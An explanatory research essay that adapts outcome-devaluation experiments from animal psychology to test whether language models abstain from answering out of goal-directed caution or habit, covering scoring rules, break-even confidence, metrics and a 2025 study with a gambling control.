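# Incentive tests of goal-directed caution in language models

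## Cautious answers, goals and habits

A language model is a computer program that developers train on a very large body of text to continue passages word by word, and then train further to hold conversations. A model usually answers the questions it receives, but sometimes it replies that it does not know, hedges its answer, or refuses. Caution means choosing a conservative output when a committed answer was possible. Its plainest form is abstention, which means declining to answer at all. Researchers have begun to test where this caution comes from by changing the incentives for it, for example by announcing that wrong answers lose points, and then checking whether the model behaves differently.

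OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes staff asking a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at the company. The chatbot gave three different dates, all of them wrong. Suppose a chatbot instead replied, "I don't know." Why would it abstain when it could have named a date?

A language model may answer a question about a date cautiously to avoid the consequences of an error. On this account, part of the computation behind the reply represents what a wrong date would lead to, such as a lost point or a misled user, and this makes the reply cautious. Such caution is goal-directed because it depends on an expectation of what it will bring about, so it changes when its consequences change. The term doesn't imply consciousness, and it applies in the same sense to a chess program's moves.

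The same words may also come from a habit, a learned response that features of the input trigger regardless of its current consequences. Perhaps training rewarded "I don't know" after questions about obscure people so often that an unfamiliar name is now enough to trigger it. Some models seem to contain machinery that could work this way. An online review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's study of the inner workings of one of its models, describes a circuit that makes the model decline to answer unless signals for a familiar name switch it off. A name can be familiar enough to switch off the circuit even when the model lacks the fact, and the model then invents an answer. The penalty for being wrong has no role in that description, though it could still have an effect elsewhere.

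A model may also be cautious because it is following an instruction. Companies that build products on a model place standing instructions before the user's first message, and one of these may read "If you are unsure, say so." If this is the source of the caution, deleting the line should remove it, even if the penalty for errors stays the same.

Finally, the model may lack a skill that the task needs. It can guess a date without knowing the birthday, but it may be unable to judge how likely the guess is to be right, or to work out from a scoring rule whether a guess at those odds is worth making. It could then abstain at the wrong moments however much depended on the result. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises this worry about behavioural tests in general, because consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather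 than the absence of a goal. The researchers ran standard capability tests on their agent before drawing conclusions about its goals.

All of these explanations can be partly true of one reply, and the reply looks the same in every case. Changing the incentives can help tell them apart. If the user adds that a wrong guess does no harm and a right one wins a prize, a model that was avoiding the harm of an error should now name a date. A model acting from habit or obeying a standing instruction would still answer "I don't know". A model that cannot weigh odds might give either answer.

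### How training could raise or lower caution

If caution is a habit, the model must have picked it up somewhere, and two methods of training are the obvious candidates.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several outputs for the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns from these choices to predict how much people will like an output. The developers then train the language model to produce outputs with high predicted scores, so whatever the raters liked becomes more common. This could make the model more cautious if raters check facts or appreciate a frank admission of ignorance, or less cautious if they cannot check a date and find a confident one more helpful than none.

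Papers disagree about whether RLHF encourages or reduces hallucinations, which are confident, plausible falsehoods. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), RLHF rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that human raters prefer responses that agree with them. But *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) lists RLHF among the effective remedies for hallucinations. The net effect on abstention probably depends on who rates the responses and what guidelines they follow. OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave, for example, ranks admitting uncertainty above giving confident information that may be wrong.

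Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the raters with a program that compares the model's final answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against tests. In the simplest version, a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0. If a guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. For a blind guess at a birthday, *p* is 1/365, and training would still favour guessing over "I don't know", which never earns a reward. If the checker subtracts points for wrong answers, guessing is better only when *p* is above a certain threshold, called the break-even confidence. RLVR could therefore teach caution as easily as recklessness, depending on what the checker rewards.

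The same arithmetic applies to benchmarks, the standard sets of questions on which developers compare their models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that hallucinations persist largely because most benchmarks give an admission of uncertainty no credit, so that developers end up optimising their models to be good test-takers. OpenAI's own figures on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, show what accuracy alone conceals. The model o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers puts o4-mini ahead by two points, although it was right on about a quarter of the questions it attempted and the newer model on nearly half. (The two models differ in much besides their caution, so the comparison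 does not reveal what made the newer one hold back.)

Partial credit for uncertainty may not solve the problem. WildBench, which grades replies to real users' messages on a ten-point scale, gives some credit for uncertainty. But *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* points out that the benchmark's grading guide suggests a lower mark for "I don't know" than for a fair answer with minor hallucinations.

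Punishing errors in training explains how a model became cautious, but it doesn't show that the model now aims to avoid errors. The finished model may work out how bad an error would be, or it may only have learned to say "I don't know" to certain kinds of questions. In familiar situations, both would lead to the same behavior. Psychologists faced this problem decades ago in studies of rats.

### Spoiling the food

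A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it expects food and wants it. Or the lever may simply trigger pressing, because pressing has so often been followed by food. Outcome devaluation tests which explanation is right by removing the value of the outcome and checking whether the action stops. *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) describes the classic version of this experiment.

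They first trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, according to a later account in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005). The rats also received a second kind of food regardless of what they did.

Next, Adams and Dickinson trained each rat to dislike one of the foods. In the experimental group, they paired eating the earned pellets with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, and the rats ate fewer pellets over several pairings. The control group came to dislike the free food instead. All the rats had therefore been ill and learned to dislike a food, and the groups differed only in whether they had earned that food by pressing a lever.

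In the test, the rats could press the lever again, but pressing now produced nothing, a procedure psychologists call extinction. If pressing had still delivered pellets, the rats could have learned during the test that it led to something nasty, and even a pure habit would have weakened. Without that feedback, a rat can hold back only by combining two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now disgusting.

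The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the controls. Adams and Dickinson confirmed afterwards that the two aversions were similarly strong, so the controls had not kept pressing merely because their aversion was weaker. An expectation about the food therefore guided the pressing in that experiment. According to the review *Predictive representations* (2024), rats tend to adjust after moderate training, but after extensive training they often keep pressing for the devalued food. That persistence became the standard sign of a habit.

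Contingency degradation attacks the other link. The food stays as attractive as ever, but the action no longer brings it about. Researchers measure the link as the difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

*A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* describes a version for rats. The experimenters divided each session into one-second periods, and the first press in a period had a 1-in-20 chance of producing a pellet. At first, periods without a press produced nothing, so ΔP was 0.05. Then the experimenters began delivering the same pellet with the same probability in periods without a press. ΔP fell to zero because pressing no longer made a pellet more likely. In comparison sessions, the free pellets had a different flavour from the earned ones, so pressing still made the earned flavour more likely. *Controlling one's world* reports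 the same precaution in primates, with two kinds of juice, to guard against the animals stopping work only because the free reward has filled them up.

A goal-directed agent should stop responding when ΔP reaches zero, but knowing that the action no longer affects the outcome is not always enough to stop the response. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* reports that patients' behavior can fail to match what they know about an action's effect. Likewise, a language model's correct explanation of a scoring rule does not show that the rule guides its answers.

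### What a failure to adjust can mean

When a rat keeps pressing a lever for food it will not eat, the experiment shows only that an expected change in behaviour did not happen. In *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues object to treating behaviour as habitual whenever it is not goal-directed. The subject may be confused, may never have learned which action leads to which outcome, or may be trying out alternatives. Small samples add to the problem, because an underpowered experiment will often miss a real adjustment. Averages can mislead in the opposite direction. In one human experiment the paper discusses, the average suggested goal-directed control, although only about a third of the participants responded more for the valued food and the rest made no such distinction.

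Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) point out in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* that devaluation tests also cannot show whether an action persists because the habit is strong or because goal-directed choice is weak. If planning fails, even a weak habit will control the action.

Ironside (2023), in *An Investigation of the Prerequisites to Goal-Directed Control*, found a version of this in a popular test for people. Participants learn which key earns which reward, are told that some rewards have lost their value, and must then respond only for the rest. The usual score is the response rate for valued rewards minus the rate for devalued ones. Someone who presses for everything scores zero, and so does someone who hardly presses at all, though only the first appears to be acting out of habit. Among Ironside's 114 participants, failures to learn how cues, actions and outcomes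 were related strongly influenced the apparent habits. Similarly, a language model that answers every question under every penalty and one that refuses every question both show zero change, but for very different reasons.

A more surprising objection is that planning alone can produce choices that don't respond to devaluation. Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023), in *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*, simulated an agent with no habit system. It chose every action by predicting the result and how much that result was worth. It also assumed, reasonably, that the same action may have different results in different situations, so it sorted its experiences into contexts and kept a separate record of causes and effects for each.

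After 30 training trials at the lever, the agent assigned most of the later food-and-illness trials to the same context as the training. It updated its record for the lever to include the illness, and pressed less. After 60 training trials, a pellet that led to illness contradicted a much longer run of pleasant ones, so the agent more often inferred that it had entered a new context and left its record for the lever unchanged. Back at the lever, it planned correctly from the old record and pressed for food that it had learned was harmful. It refused pellets when the simulation offered them without the lever, because that situation resembled the illness trials more closely. Psychologists had taken this combination of refusing the food and still working for it as evidence against planning.

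A simulation shows only what is possible, and Garrett and colleagues think brains probably use simpler, habit-like shortcuts as well. They also concede that their account explains contingency degradation less well. An agent that infers a new context after the lever stops working would not initially expect pressing to bring a reward there, so it should press less. This is a good reason to run both kinds of experiment.

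Success in a devaluation test has its own ambiguity. An animal could pass without planning anything step by step if it had stored a map of which outcomes tend to follow each action, what reinforcement-learning researchers call a successor representation. In simplified form, the value of an action *a* is then

V(*a*) = Σ M(*a*, *o*) R(*o*)

where M(*a*, *o*) is the stored expectation of how often outcome *o* follows, R(*o*) is its current worth, and the sum runs over all outcomes. When illness lowers R for the pellets, V falls at once, although M is an old average that nobody has recomputed. *Predictive representations* notes that the early devaluation experiments changed only the rewards and so could not distinguish such a map from real planning. An animal of this kind still acts on what its action is likely to bring about, so its behaviour is goal-directed. It would stumble when the links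 between actions and outcomes changed, because the stored map would then be out of date.

### From levers to sentences

Most experiments on language models do not change the weights, the numbers inside the model that training has adjusted. This makes the test phase of the rat experiment easy to reproduce. Researchers can put each question in a fresh conversation and never reveal whether the answer was right, so the model cannot learn during the test. The training phase is harder to reproduce because it ended before the researchers began. Unless they train a model themselves, they cannot compare the effects of light and heavy practice at saying "I don't know".

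Devaluation and contingency degradation can both be applied to abstention. Abstaining avoids wrong answers, and a penalty for errors makes avoiding them valuable. Removing the penalty is therefore a form of devaluation. Degrading the contingency would mean keeping the penalty for errors but applying it to abstentions as well, so that a model could no longer avoid it by abstaining.

The outcome a model "receives" is a sentence in the prompt. It gets no pellets, and any points it earns usually have no further effect. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) has an unusually clean example of the method. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations under pairs of prompts that differed only in the stated consequence of success, such as a number of lives saved in a particular country. Judges who could not see the consequence compared the two texts to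 find out whether the model had done better work for the outcome it preferred.

Experiments with people have already used announcements to devalue rewards. Gillan and colleagues had people earn gold and silver coins worth 25 cents each, at a cost of one cent per choice. After 200 trials they announced that the container for one colour was full, so more coins of that colour would earn nothing, and then tested the participants without showing them any more results. *Motivational control of habits* describes an earlier experiment in which people heard that a currency had crashed, and a symbol tied to that currency stopped speeding up their responses. An announcement can therefore devalue a reward, as lithium chloride does in animal experiments, at least for people who expect real money.

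Gillan and colleagues took two precautions that seem worth copying with models. Participants had to answer all seven questions on a test of the rules correctly before they could start. After the announcement, each person had four seconds to collect coins freely from the screen, which showed whether the announcement had changed what they wanted. The nearest equivalent for a model is probably a separate question about which choice earns more under the stated scoring. If the model cannot answer correctly, its failure to adjust suggests a missing skill.

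Researchers disagree about whether rats must experience an outcome's changed value before they adjust their behaviour. Balleine and colleagues recount experiments in which a single pairing of sucrose with illness reduced lever pressing only if the rats had tasted the sucrose again afterwards. The psychologist Robert Rescorla found a reduction without the second taste in other experiments. A model that reads about a penalty has no equivalent of that taste. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes an experiment, not yet run, to get around this. The researchers would push a model's internal activity in a positive or negative direction after its moves in a maze, with no feedback in words. They would then stop the pushing and test whether the model had learned which tiles to seek and which to avoid. The model would learn within one conversation, with its weights unchanged.

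The reliance on sentences creates a deeper problem. In the rat experiment, the rat learns before the test that the food has become undesirable, and nothing in the test chamber signals this change. A habit triggered by the lever cannot reflect the change, so a drop in pressing counts as evidence of a goal. In the language-model version, the information about the change is part of the input when the model chooses, so a habit can respond to it.

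A model may abstain more when a prompt mentions a penalty because of a conditional habit, a learned rule that it applies without working out what the penalty implies. It might learn such a rule from text about exams with negative marking, which often advises leaving doubtful answers blank. The penalty may also act as an implicit instruction to be careful. In both cases the model abstains more when the penalty for errors is larger, as a goal-directed model would, so the conditional habit is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out.

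Animal and human research offers partial parallels. *Stimulus control of habits* reports habits in a two-lever task that were specific to one stimulus and also insensitive to devaluation, so a response can depend closely on a cue without depending on its own result. Liljeholm, Dunne and O'Doherty (2015), in *Differentiating neural systems mediating the acquisition versus expression*, compared dependence on cues with dependence on results in a single task. Participants earned money by keeping four beakers filled. In one condition, an abstract symbol determined which key sequence would refill the empty beaker. In the other, each sequence always refilled the same beaker, whatever the symbol. Participants could keep the beakers full by following either rule. The researchers then made one beaker irrelevant, so that participants lost a tenth of a point for refilling it and gained nothing. They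 expected people to go on refilling it more often in the symbol condition, because no action had become tied to a particular result.

A test can detect a conditional habit by making the cue and the consequence favor opposite responses. For example, a researcher could tell a model that a correct answer earns one point and that a wrong or blank answer loses three. Any guess with some chance of being right then beats abstaining, so a model that works out the consequences should always answer, while a model that reacts to the mention of a penalty will abstain. A subtler rule, such as abstaining more when penalties are larger, would pass many simple tests, and a long enough list of such rules would produce exactly the same behavior as the calculation. An experiment can exclude only the rules that predict different behavior from the goal under the conditions tested.

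## How an incentive test is built and scored

To tell whether a model works out consequences or follows a rule, a researcher first needs to know which choice a correct calculation would lead to, and three payoffs and one probability are enough to work that out.

Suppose a correct answer earns *C* points, a wrong answer earns *W* points (usually a negative number) and abstaining earns *A* points. If the model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *pC* + (1 − *p*)*W* on average, while abstaining earns *A* whatever the truth is. Answering is at least as good when

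*pC* + (1 − *p*)*W* ≥ *A*

Subtracting *W* from both sides leaves *p*(*C* − *W*) ≥ *A* − *W*. As long as a correct answer earns more than a wrong one, the rule is therefore

answer when *p* ≥ (*A* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

The fraction on the right is the break-even confidence. Many tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, and deduct λ points for an error. Then *W* = −λ, and the fraction reduces to λ/(1+λ). *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives this threshold for a range of penalties up to λ = 100. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) inverts the relation. A user names the confidence *p* that an answer must reach, and the matching penalty is *p*/(1−*p*), so 80% confidence corresponds to λ = 4.

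An error penalty is equivalent to a reward for abstaining. Suppose λ = 9, so a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and abstaining earns 0. Adding 9 to each payoff gives 10, 0 and 9, and dividing by 10 then gives 1, 0 and 0.9. Neither step changes which choice is better, because both apply equally to every outcome. A 9-point penalty for errors therefore creates the same incentive as no penalty and a reward of 0.9 for saying "I don't know". In general, the equivalent reward is λ/(1+λ), which is also the break-even confidence.

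Different payoffs can have the same break-even confidence, so a researcher can compare them to check whether a model responds to the incentive or to the wording. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) announced many combinations of the three payoffs. The break-even confidence is 0.6 when an error loses one point and abstaining earns 0.2, and also when errors carry no penalty and abstaining earns 0.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini abstained on 31% of questions under the first scheme and 27% under the second. A gap like this is evidence that a model isn't calculating average points exactly, but the model could still have a goal and give losses more weight than missed gains of the same size, as people often do.

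### A worked example

Suppose a test has equal numbers of four kinds of question, and the model's chances of being right on them are 30%, 60%, 80% and 95%. The model can tell which kind each question is. At each penalty, its best policy is to answer only the questions on which its confidence reaches the break-even value.

| Error penalty λ | Break-even confidence | Best share of abstentions | Points per question, best policy | Points per question, always answering |
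|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.663 | 0.663 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 25% | 0.425 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 50% | 0.250 | −0.350 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 75% | 0.125 | −2.375 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 100% | 0 | −33.088 |

At λ = 9, for example, only the questions with 95% confidence are worth answering. Answering one earns 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points on average, and these questions make up a quarter of the test, so the best policy averages 0.125 points per question. A model that answers everything is right 66.25% of the time and averages 0.6625 − 0.3375 × 9 = −2.375 points per question.

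A model could instead abstain by habit, without working anything out. One such model might abstain on the quarter of the questions that mention obscure people, whatever the scoring. Another might abstain on half the questions whenever the prompt mentions a penalty.

| Error penalty λ | Goal-directed | Habit | Conditional habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
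| 9 | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 25% | 50% |

A test with only λ = 0 and λ = 3 can't distinguish the conditional habit from the goal, because both produce the same abstention rates. Comparing zero with any positive penalty is enough to identify the plain habit, whose rate doesn't change. Identifying the conditional habit takes at least two positive penalties, far enough apart that a model weighing the odds would abstain on more questions at the higher one. The levels of 25% and 50% are arbitrary, so the evidence is whether abstention keeps rising after the first jump.

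A zero-penalty prompt may not distinguish a plain habit of abstaining from one triggered by the mention of points for an incorrect answer. Wang and colleagues changed only the number in their prompts from one penalty to the next. At λ = 0, such a prompt would still mention those points, so the triggered habit would already be active and its abstention rate would be the same at every penalty. Adding a prompt that allows abstention without mentioning points would reveal the increase in abstention caused by the phrase. Zong and colleagues include such a prompt among their comparisons.

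A conditional habit could also vary more smoothly than the one in the table. After a model was trained by He and colleagues with confidence targets in its prompts, its abstention rate rose from about 19% at a target of 0.1 to 49% at a target of 0.9. A graded response to a stated target can therefore come from training on such targets.

Multiplying every payoff by ten makes the penalty in the prompt look much worse but leaves the break-even confidence unchanged, so a model should abstain more only if it goes by the size of the penalty instead of weighing the odds. GPT-5 mini's behaviour changed little when Zong and colleagues multiplied their payoffs by 10, 100 and 1,000. This counts against a rule based on the raw penalty, but the model could still be using a rule based on the ratio between the penalty and the reward, which is most of what the correct calculation requires.

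### What a missing skill would look like

The table assumes that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right and use that estimate. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into three skills: answering the question, estimating how likely the answer is to be right, and weighing that estimate against the payoffs.

A model that can weigh payoffs but is bad at estimating its chances of being right may abstain more as the penalty rises, as a goal-directed model should, but abstain on the wrong questions. In the worked example at λ = 3, a model that abstained on a random half of the questions would match the best policy's abstention rate. But it would lose an average of 0.175 points per question, while the best policy would gain 0.25.

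A model that can estimate its chances but cannot weigh them against the payoffs would probably show a flat or erratic abstention rate. It should do better if the prompt states how confident it must be to answer. Wang and colleagues never gave their models this break-even confidence, because they wanted to know whether the models would adapt without it. A flat result could therefore come from a failure to do the arithmetic or from indifference to the penalty. Wu and colleagues separated these possibilities with a gambling task in which the model only has to weigh odds, without answering a question.

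### Easy questions hide the difference

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on every question in a test. If the penalty for a wrong answer is λ, always answering earns an average of 0.95 − 0.05λ points per question. That average is still 0.70 at λ = 5, reaches zero, the score for abstaining, at λ = 19, and is −0.30 at λ = 25. If a researcher tried only penalties of 1, 3 and 5 and the model never abstained, this would not be evidence that it answers out of habit, because a model that perfectly maximized its expected score would never abstain at those penalties either.

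Wang and colleagues tested models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. They compared each choice to answer or abstain with the best choice given the model's stated confidence. At penalties of 10 and above, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick made the best choice on 99% of the maths problems but only 27% of the exam questions. A model that answers almost every question can score very well on this measure when nearly all its answers are right.

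Uniformly hard questions cause the opposite problem. If a model has a 5% chance of answering each question correctly, the break-even confidence rises above 5% once λ passes about 0.05. The best policy therefore switches from answering every question to abstaining on every question at a very small penalty, and a strong conditional habit would produce the same switch. A useful test needs questions of mixed difficulty, so that each increase in the penalty gives a goal-directed model more questions to abstain on.

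### Measuring the response

The simplest measure is the slope of the abstention rate against the penalty for errors, λ. It requires no information about the model's confidence, but the raw penalty makes a poor horizontal axis. In the worked example, the best policy abstains on 25 percentage points more of the questions when λ goes from 0 to 1, and on another 25 when λ goes from 9 to 100. The slope therefore appears to fall from 25 to about 0.3 percentage points per unit of penalty, although the policy is optimal throughout. Plotting abstention against the break-even confidence avoids this, because that confidence rises only from 0.9 to 0.990 when λ goes from 9 to 100.

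Wang and colleagues measure policy consistency, the share of questions on which the model's choice agrees with the best choice for its own stated confidence, *c*. They use it because a slope can't show whether the model abstained on the right questions. The model should answer when *c* ≥ λ/(1+λ) and abstain otherwise. In the worked example, a model that always answers has a consistency of 100% at λ = 0, 50% at λ = 3 and 0% at λ = 100, because the threshold rises while its behaviour stays the same.

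Policy consistency counts a narrow misjudgment and a terrible one equally. Regret measures how much the misjudgment costs, as the expected points from the best choice minus the expected points from the actual one. If the model answers at λ = 9 with a confidence of 0.8, it expects to lose 1 point, and it could have had 0 by abstaining, so its regret is 1. With a confidence of 0.3, its regret would be 6. Large penalties inflate these figures, so Wang and colleagues divide by 1 + λ. The result, normalized regret, is

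|*c* − λ/(1+λ)| when the model makes the wrong choice, and 0 when it makes the right one

The two examples then give 0.1 and 0.6, the distances between the model's confidence and the threshold of 0.9.

Policy consistency and normalized regret both rely on the model's stated confidence. A model that claimed to be 100% sure of every answer, and never abstained, would have perfect consistency and no regret at any penalty, however often it was wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 and above, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-Think did better than DeepSeek-V3.2-Think on both measures, with a consistency of 0.49 against 0.12 and a normalized regret of 0.025 against 0.174. But DeepSeek lost fewer points, with an average score of −0.61 against −0.79 after the same division by 1 + λ. Qwen's average stated confidence was 0.94, so its own estimates often justified answers that turned out to be wrong.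 Any report of such a test should therefore include the actual points alongside the measures that depend on confidence.

The timing of the confidence question also matters. If the model states its confidence in the same reply as its decision, the penalty may influence both, or the model may pick a number that fits what it has decided to do. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a separate step in which a model sees a question with its own earlier answer and chooses one of ten confidence classes. The top class, "Almost certain", covers 0.9 to 1.0, which is too coarse to distinguish an answer worth giving at λ = 9 from one worth giving at λ = 100.

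Zong and colleagues use abstention informedness, which is the share of wrong answers the model withheld, plus the share of correct answers it kept, minus 1. The score doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. A model that withholds every wrong answer and keeps every correct one scores 1. A model that abstains at random scores about 0, however often it abstains, because it withholds about the same share of correct answers as wrong ones.

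To calculate it, the researcher must know whether the withheld answers would have been right. Zong and colleagues had the model give a best guess after every "I don't know" and scored the guess. They asked for the guess in the same reply, so the model could collect the points for abstaining and still name an answer. This may have encouraged the model to abstain more than it would if abstaining left the user without an answer. Asking for the guess in a fresh conversation would remove this incentive, although the model might then give a different answer.

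Informedness measures the skill of choosing what to withhold, and it shouldn't keep rising with the penalty. For the best policy in the worked example, it is 0 at λ = 0, where the model withholds nothing. It rises to 0.41 at λ = 1 and 0.48 at λ = 3, then falls to 0.32 at λ = 9 and 0 at λ = 100, where the model withholds everything. A researcher who ranked the five conditions by informedness would therefore put λ = 0 and λ = 100 last, even though the model's decisions there are correct. Researchers need to read informedness together with the slope. A steep slope with no informedness suggests that the model reacts to the penalty but can't pick out its errors, while good informedness with no slope suggests that it can recognise doubtful answers but doesn't adjust to the penalty for errors.

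### Raising the penalty and removing it

If a model abstains more when a prompt raises the penalty for errors, it can add caution when given a reason to. This doesn't explain why the model is cautious when no penalty is mentioned. Its usual "I don't know" could still be a habit, even if it also responds to announced penalties.

The reverse test applies outcome devaluation to caution the model already shows. The prompt states that a correct answer earns a point and a wrong answer loses no points, which lowers the break-even confidence to 0. The model should then stop abstaining if it abstained to save points, but continue if it abstained out of habit.

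Wu and colleagues included both extremes in their test. In one setting, a correct answer earned 1 point and an error had no penalty, so the model had no reason to refuse. In another, a correct answer earned nothing and an error lost 1 point. The break-even confidence in that setting is 1, so refusing is the best choice for a model with any doubt.

Some of the less extreme settings also let a researcher detect excess caution without measuring the model's confidence. Each question had four options and one correct answer, so a blind guess had a 25% chance of being correct. With 3 points for a correct answer and 1 point lost for an error, the break-even confidence is 0.25, and guessing blindly earns nothing on average. With 4 or 8 points for a correct answer, the break-even confidence falls to 0.2 or 0.11. At those two settings, every refusal is a mistake, whatever the model knows, because its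 best option has at least a 25% chance of being correct unless its estimates are wrong.

Testing in both directions also covers models that one direction alone can't test. A model that already answers everything under ordinary conditions has no caution to remove, so only a higher penalty can test it. A model that refuses nearly everything has little room to become more cautious, so only removing the penalty can show whether its refusals depend on the penalty. Using both directions can also reveal a one-sided rule. A model may have learned to be careful when a prompt mentions losses but not to be bold when a prompt rules them out. Its abstention would then rise with the penalty but not fall when the penalty is removed.

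A prompt meant to remove the penalty for errors has to state explicitly that there is none. Otherwise, a model might reasonably assume that a wrong answer would mislead someone and so still do harm. The prompt should also give the score for abstaining, since the break-even confidence depends on that too. Zong and colleagues left this score out of some of their schemes, so a model given those prompts would have had to assume that "I don't know" was worth zero.

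Even telling a model explicitly that errors lose no points removes only its points-based reason to abstain. If it still abstains on a fifth of the questions, it may be doing so out of habit or to avoid giving a user false information, which could be harmful regardless of the score. A prompt could make the second explanation less likely by adding that nobody will read or rely on the answers, though the model might not believe this.

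## Points for answering or refusing, with a gambling control

In March 2025, Wu and colleagues published an early systematic test that included both raising the penalty for errors and removing it. They tested six models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the experiment is now more useful for its controls than for its scores.

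The four-option questions came from three benchmarks: 1,273 from MedQA, which draws on medical licensing exams; 1,531 from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects; and 448 from GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The prompt listed the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, and told the model to score as high as possible. The model had to reason first and then reply with a letter from A to D, or with N to refuse, which always earned 0 points.

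Dividing both payoffs by the reward for a correct answer gives the error penalty λ. The last three columns show the share of GPQA questions that three of the models refused.

| Points if correct, if wrong | λ | Break-even confidence | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −1 | no finite value | 1 | 7% | 42% | 6% |
| 1, −8 | 8 | 0.89 | 6% | 22% | 5% |
| 1, −4 | 4 | 0.8 | 4% | 16% | 4% |
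| 4, −1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| 8, −1 | 0.125 | 0.11 | 3% | 6% | 3% |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% | 2% | 2% |

The models failed more dramatically in the top row, where refusing guaranteed the highest possible score whatever the odds. They refused only 6–42% of the questions. Overconfidence may explain part of this, since a model that was completely sure of an answer would have lost nothing by giving it. But the overconfidence would have to be extreme, because GPT-4o's score when it had to answer every question implies that it was right only about 52% of the time.

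Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded to the payoffs. Its refusal rate rose in several steps from 2% to 42%, which doesn't fit a rule of refusing a fixed share of questions whenever a prompt mentions a penalty. The refusal rates of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro changed by only a few percentage points across the whole range of payoffs.

The bottom row, where wrong answers lose no points, comes closest to a devaluation test of existing caution. The three models still refused 1–2% of the questions. This falls short of the best policy, but it amounts to about a dozen questions at most for each model. Some of these refusals may have had nothing to do with caution. For example, a model might choose N because the answer it worked out matches none of the options.

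It is also unclear how often the models would have chosen N if the prompt hadn't mentioned points, because the comparison prompt without points offered no way to refuse. If they would have refused 2% of the questions, their caution survived the removal of the penalty, but if they would have refused 20%, nearly all of it disappeared. The result is therefore weak evidence for a habit of refusing, and the models' failure to refuse at high penalties is more puzzling.

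### Four boxes and one prize

One possible explanation is that the models couldn't weigh odds against payoffs. Wu and colleagues tested this with a task called "pure gambling". In the prompt, one of four identical boxes contains a prize. The model can open box A, B, C or D, or choose N and open none. The model doesn't need to know any science or judge its own reliability, because every box has a one-in-four chance of holding the prize. The researchers wrote 100 versions of the prompt, with temple doors, game-show curtains or playing cards in place of the boxes, and used the same six pairs of payoffs.

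| Points for prize, for empty box | Expected points from opening a box | GPT-4o refused | Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused | Gemini 1.5 Pro refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −1 | −0.75 | 99% | 93% | 98% |
| 1, −8 | −5.75 | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| 1, −4 | −2.75 | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| 4, −1 | 0.25 | 4% | 2% | 8% |
| 8, −1 | 1.25 | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When playing could only lose points, the three models refused 93–99% of the time, up from 6–42%. They always played when an empty box carried no penalty. All three now chose almost perfectly, even GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose choices had barely changed with the payoffs on GPQA.

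The models' written reasoning also differed between the tasks. In a later version of the paper, Wu and colleagues report reading 100 replies from each task. The models calculated expected values in 95 of the gambling replies but in only 4 of the GPQA replies, and all 4 of those calculations were correct. In one reply without a calculation, the model put its confidence at 95% and decided, at λ = 8, that the potential loss outweighed the potential gain. But answering was worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points. This reply is consistent with a conditional habit of becoming cautious when the penalty is large, without working out what the penalty implies.

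However, the gambling task is an easy test of weighing odds. The chance of success is always 25%, and most of the payoffs make the right choice obvious. A model could get all six rows right with the crude rule of refusing whenever the possible loss is bigger than the possible gain. A prize of 2 points and a loss of 1 would expose this rule, because a model following it would play even though opening a box would lose a quarter of a point on average. The calculations in the replies suggest that the models were doing more than this, but the puzzles also resemble textbook exercises on expected value, so the wording alone may have prompted the models to calculate.

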